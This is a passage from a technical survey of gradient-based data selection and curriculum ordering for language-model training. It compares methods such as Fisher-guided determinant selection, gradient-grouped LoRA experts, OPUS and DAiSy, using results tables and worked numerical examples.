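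A related objective uses the determinant of I + G, where G is the sum of the outer products of the selected gradients with themselves. This determinant is 3 for two copies of (1, 0) and 4 for (1, 0) and (0, 1). Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, used its logarithm to choose medical texts for further training of a 1.1-billion-parameter model. They rescaled the gradients in two ways, one stressing the parameters that matter most for general text and the other those that matter least, and added the two scores. The table shows changes in average accuracy, in points.

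| How the medical texts were chosen | Gain on medical tests | Loss on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.2 | 3.5 |
| Texts the model predicts worst | +1.3 | 5.2 |
| Determinant, raw gradients | +2.0 | 2.0 |
| Best individual scores, rescaled gradients | +3.0 | 2.2 |
| Determinant, rescaled gradients | +5.5 | 0.4 |

Diversity and rescaling each helped, and together they helped much more. In the version that stresses parameters important for general text, selecting by the determinant gave gradients with an average pairwise cosine of 0.12, compared with 0.30 when selecting by the best individual scores. The main comparison doesn't include an embedding method, so it doesn't show how well one would have done.

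For instruction data, *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) attributes its improvement over taking the top-ranked examples mainly to variety among the selected gradients. The method needed a sufficient warm-up run. After a warm-up on 0.5% of the data, it did worse than random selection. *SPICE* (2026) combines a determinant term with a penalty on gradients that oppose one another. At a budget of 10%, its selections scored 22.0 on a determinant-based measure of diversity, compared with 4.9 for LESS, which ranks examples one at a time.

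Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection*, tested embeddings and gradients together. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on 128 worked solutions, chosen from 4,096 written by language models. One version used only the model's hidden states for each question to pick questions in directions that mattered for the target but that the existing data covered poorly. The model fine-tuned on this selection scored 85.19% on school arithmetic.

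The full method first used gradients to shortlist solutions that should lower the loss on real problems, then applied the same coverage rule. It reached 87.34%, answering 22 more of the 1,024 test questions correctly. Only 65% of the candidate solutions had passed a check for correctness, and a question's hidden state contains no information about whether its answer is wrong. Embeddings may therefore be enough to measure variety among questions, but judging solutions requires a measure that depends on the answers, such as the loss gradient.

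### Separate experts for conflicting examples

Some examples conflict, so a gradient step on one undoes part of a step on another. Sridharan and colleagues deal with this by splitting instruction data into groups with aligned gradients and training a separate LoRA adapter, called an expert, on each group. After a warm-up on 5% of the data, they estimate the number of groups from a small sample. They then assign each example to the group whose average gradient has the highest cosine similarity to the example's gradient, updating the averages as they go. A small text classifier, called the router, sends each new question to one expert.

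The table shows accuracy for Llama-2-7B. The mixed dataset combines finance, children's stories, code and mathematics, and MATH contains competition problems.

| Training | Mixed data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter for all data | 48.1 | 47.6 | 28.4 |
| Experts on random groups | 38.3 | 35.4 | 24.3 |
| Experts on groups by embedding | 53.3 | 53.1 | 32.9 |
| Experts on groups by gradient | 59.1 | 54.7 | 46.8 |

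Grouping by embedding did nearly as well as grouping by gradient on GSM8K but much worse on MATH. On the mixed data, the embedding method used five groups and the gradient method used seven. On MATH, five groups also worked best for the gradient method, so the number of groups does not explain the gap there.

The router picked the right gradient group 99.4% of the time from the text of a question alone, and comparing the question's embedding with each group's average embedding was right 95.1% of the time. The text therefore contains nearly all the information that defines the groups. However, clustering the embeddings produced less useful groups, and the gradients were needed to find better ones.

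Sridharan and colleagues also state a theorem that the gradients in each group vary no more than those in the whole dataset. The proof rests on the law of total variance, which guarantees this only for the average over groups. If 98 examples have a one-number gradient of 0, one has 8 and one has 18, the two-group split with the least variation within groups puts 8 and 18 together. Their variance is 25, while that of the whole dataset is 3.8.

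### Selecting data at every pretraining step

A selection made before training cannot adapt as the model changes. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *OPUS*, therefore select data at every step of pretraining. The method draws more candidates than it needs, scores them at the current parameters and trains on only some of them. The score of a candidate is

η u·g_T − η² u·Σu′,

where u is the candidate's gradient after the optimiser's rescaling, g_T is the gradient on a set of target texts, and the sum runs over the candidates already chosen.

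The first term measures alignment with the target. The second accounts for how steps on the chosen candidates change the target's gradient, to about g_T − ηHΣu′, where H is the Hessian of the target loss. The score replaces H with the identity matrix because H is far too large to compute.

Suppose the target gradient is (0.75, 0.25), the optimiser does no rescaling, and the batch already contains an example with gradient (1, 0). A second copy scores 0.75η − η² and an example with gradient (0, 1) scores 0.25η, so the copy scores higher when the learning rate η is below 0.5. How strongly the score discourages duplicates therefore depends on the learning rate and on an arbitrary curvature. OPUS also adds variety by drawing candidates at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be drawn.

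Wang and colleagues report 2.2% higher average accuracy than with random data across ten benchmarks, with 4.7% more computation. Fan and Jaggi (2026), in *DAiSy*, measured much higher overhead. In their runs with a 124-million-parameter model, a step with OPUS took about 4.5 times as long as an ordinary one, and 7.3 times as long when OPUS selected whole documents instead of fixed-length blocks. Ordinary training finished in 28.8 GPU-hours with a loss of 3.519 on the target benchmarks, while OPUS had only reached 3.625 after the same time.

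The two overhead estimates probably cover different work. Scoring the first 512 tokens of each 2,048-token block, for twice as many blocks as the model trains on, takes half as much model computation as an ordinary training step. The 4.7% presumably covers only the work beyond those scoring passes. The measured times also depend on Fan and Jaggi's implementation.

Scoring more candidates allows better choices but takes more computation. *OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) shows that the gain from one step of selection equals the spread of the scores times a factor that depends only on the fraction kept. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the factor is 0.80 when the method keeps half the candidates and 1.27 when it keeps a quarter. Dividing by the number of candidates scored for each one kept gives 0.40 and 0.32. This value is highest when the method keeps half,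 so the best ratio is two candidates for each one kept.

How much the candidates' scores vary depends on the optimiser. Lion mixes the new gradient with a running average of past ones, then keeps only the sign of the result for each parameter. A single candidate rarely flips a sign, so all candidates score nearly the same and selecting among them helps little. *OptiSelect* found that scores based on AdamW, a common variant of Adam, worked best even when the model was trained with a different optimiser, Muon.

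Fan and Jaggi's own method avoids the extra passes. It embeds every document once, before training. During training, the ordinary backward pass supplies gradient scores for the documents in the batch, and a linear model learns to predict those scores from the embeddings. Scoring a new candidate then takes a single dot product. The table compares the method's average accuracy on eight benchmarks with that of plain embedding similarity to the target. Each figure comes from one run.

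| Model size | Candidates per document kept | Random | Embedding similarity | DAiSy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | about 4 | 43.22 | 45.11 | 45.15 |
| 124 million | about 64 | 43.22 | 46.38 | 48.52 |
| 720 million | about 4 | 49.01 | 51.63 | 52.40 |
| 720 million | about 64 | 49.01 | 51.84 | 54.11 |

Embedding similarity did almost as well as the learned scores when there were few candidates, but the learned scores were about two points better when there were many. Both methods use the same embeddings. They differ because similarity treats all features of the target as equally important, while the linear model learns from gradients which features currently predict a fall in the loss.

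Selection also raised the smaller model's loss on ordinary web text, from 2.887 to 3.278 when keeping one in 64 candidate documents. When the target was a sample of ordinary web text, selection did not help, since random data already matched the target.

In another experiment, Fan and Jaggi limited the data to 10 billion tokens, so that the model had to train on the same documents more than once, and compared penalties for redundant choices.

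| Penalty | Loss on target tasks | Loss on web text | Documents used at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.325 | 3.081 | 42.6% |
| Embedding similarity to the rest of the batch | 3.369 | 2.991 | 59.1% |
| Gradient similarity to the rest of the batch | 3.313 | 3.044 | 49.1% |
| Gradient similarity to recent steps | 3.305 | 3.043 | 48.5% |

The gradient penalties lowered both the web-text loss and the target loss. The embedding penalty lowered the web-text loss the most of the three but raised the target loss, so neither kind of penalty is better on both. The improvements on the target tasks are only 0.01 to 0.02 and come from single runs, so they may not recur.

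### The order of examples

Curriculum learning presents training examples in a planned order, often from easy to hard. The order hardly matters for two small steps. Suppose the model f(x) = wx starts at w = 1 and trains on A (x = 2, y = 6) and C (x = 1, y = 0) with a learning rate of 0.01 and squared-error loss ½(f(x) − y)². Training on A and then C gives w = 1.0692, and the reverse order gives 1.0704. The difference of 0.0012 is less than 2% of the total movement, and halving the learning rate would cut it to about 0.0003. Over thousands of steps such differences can add up, because the features a network learns early affect all later gradients.

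Some curricula use gradients to choose what to train on next. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) describes one for reinforcement learning on several domains. It keeps a running average of each domain's gradient direction and favours domains whose averages have a high mean cosine with the others. The four-example dataset shows a weakness of such a rule. Each copy of (1, 0) has a mean cosine of 0.67 with the other three gradients, while (0, 1) has a mean of 0, so the rule would neglect the only example that teaches anything different.

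Agreement with a separate target avoids this problem if the target is varied enough. *GradAlign* regularly reselects problems by how well their gradients agree with those of a small set of target problems. Training directly on the target problems gave better results on them, but the gains did not carry over to other tests. When half the rewards were random, ranking by cosine worked better than ranking by dot product because it separated the corrupted problems more clearly.

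It is harder to show that the order itself helps, because many curricula also change how often the model sees each example. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) controls for this by comparing an easy-to-hard order with a fixed mixture and a hard-to-easy order, all with the same total exposure to each level of difficulty. It concludes that part of the benefit comes from when the model sees the examples.

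Jing and colleagues tested ordering separately from their filter. Sorting problems from easy to hard raised average accuracy from 49.5% to 50.9%, and drawing each batch from one group of similar problems raised it to 49.8%. Doing both gave 52.5%, about the same as filtering alone. Adding the filter to both gave 52.6%, but the model reached a target accuracy in 333 steps on average, compared with 427 for the filter alone.

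In their study, a little variety within each batch worked best. The researchers started each batch of 128 with problems from one group, then swapped some of them with another batch. Swapping eight problems led to a better model than swapping none, 16, or 32.

A random order can also match a curriculum. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) fine-tuned a language model to design neural networks, in five stages arranged by similarity. When the stages were shuffled, the best score was practically the same as the curriculum's at two stages (0.516 against 0.516, and 0.387 against 0.388) and higher at another (0.387 against 0.322). The curriculum was clearly better at only one stage (0.322 against 0.258). This was a single run on a narrow task, and the shuffled run was less stable from epoch to epoch.

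These three tests ordered examples by difficulty or by similarity between examples, not by gradient agreement. The gradient-based curricula change which examples the model sees as well as when it sees them. A direct test would fix the examples and the number of times each appears, and compare an order based on gradient agreement with a random one.
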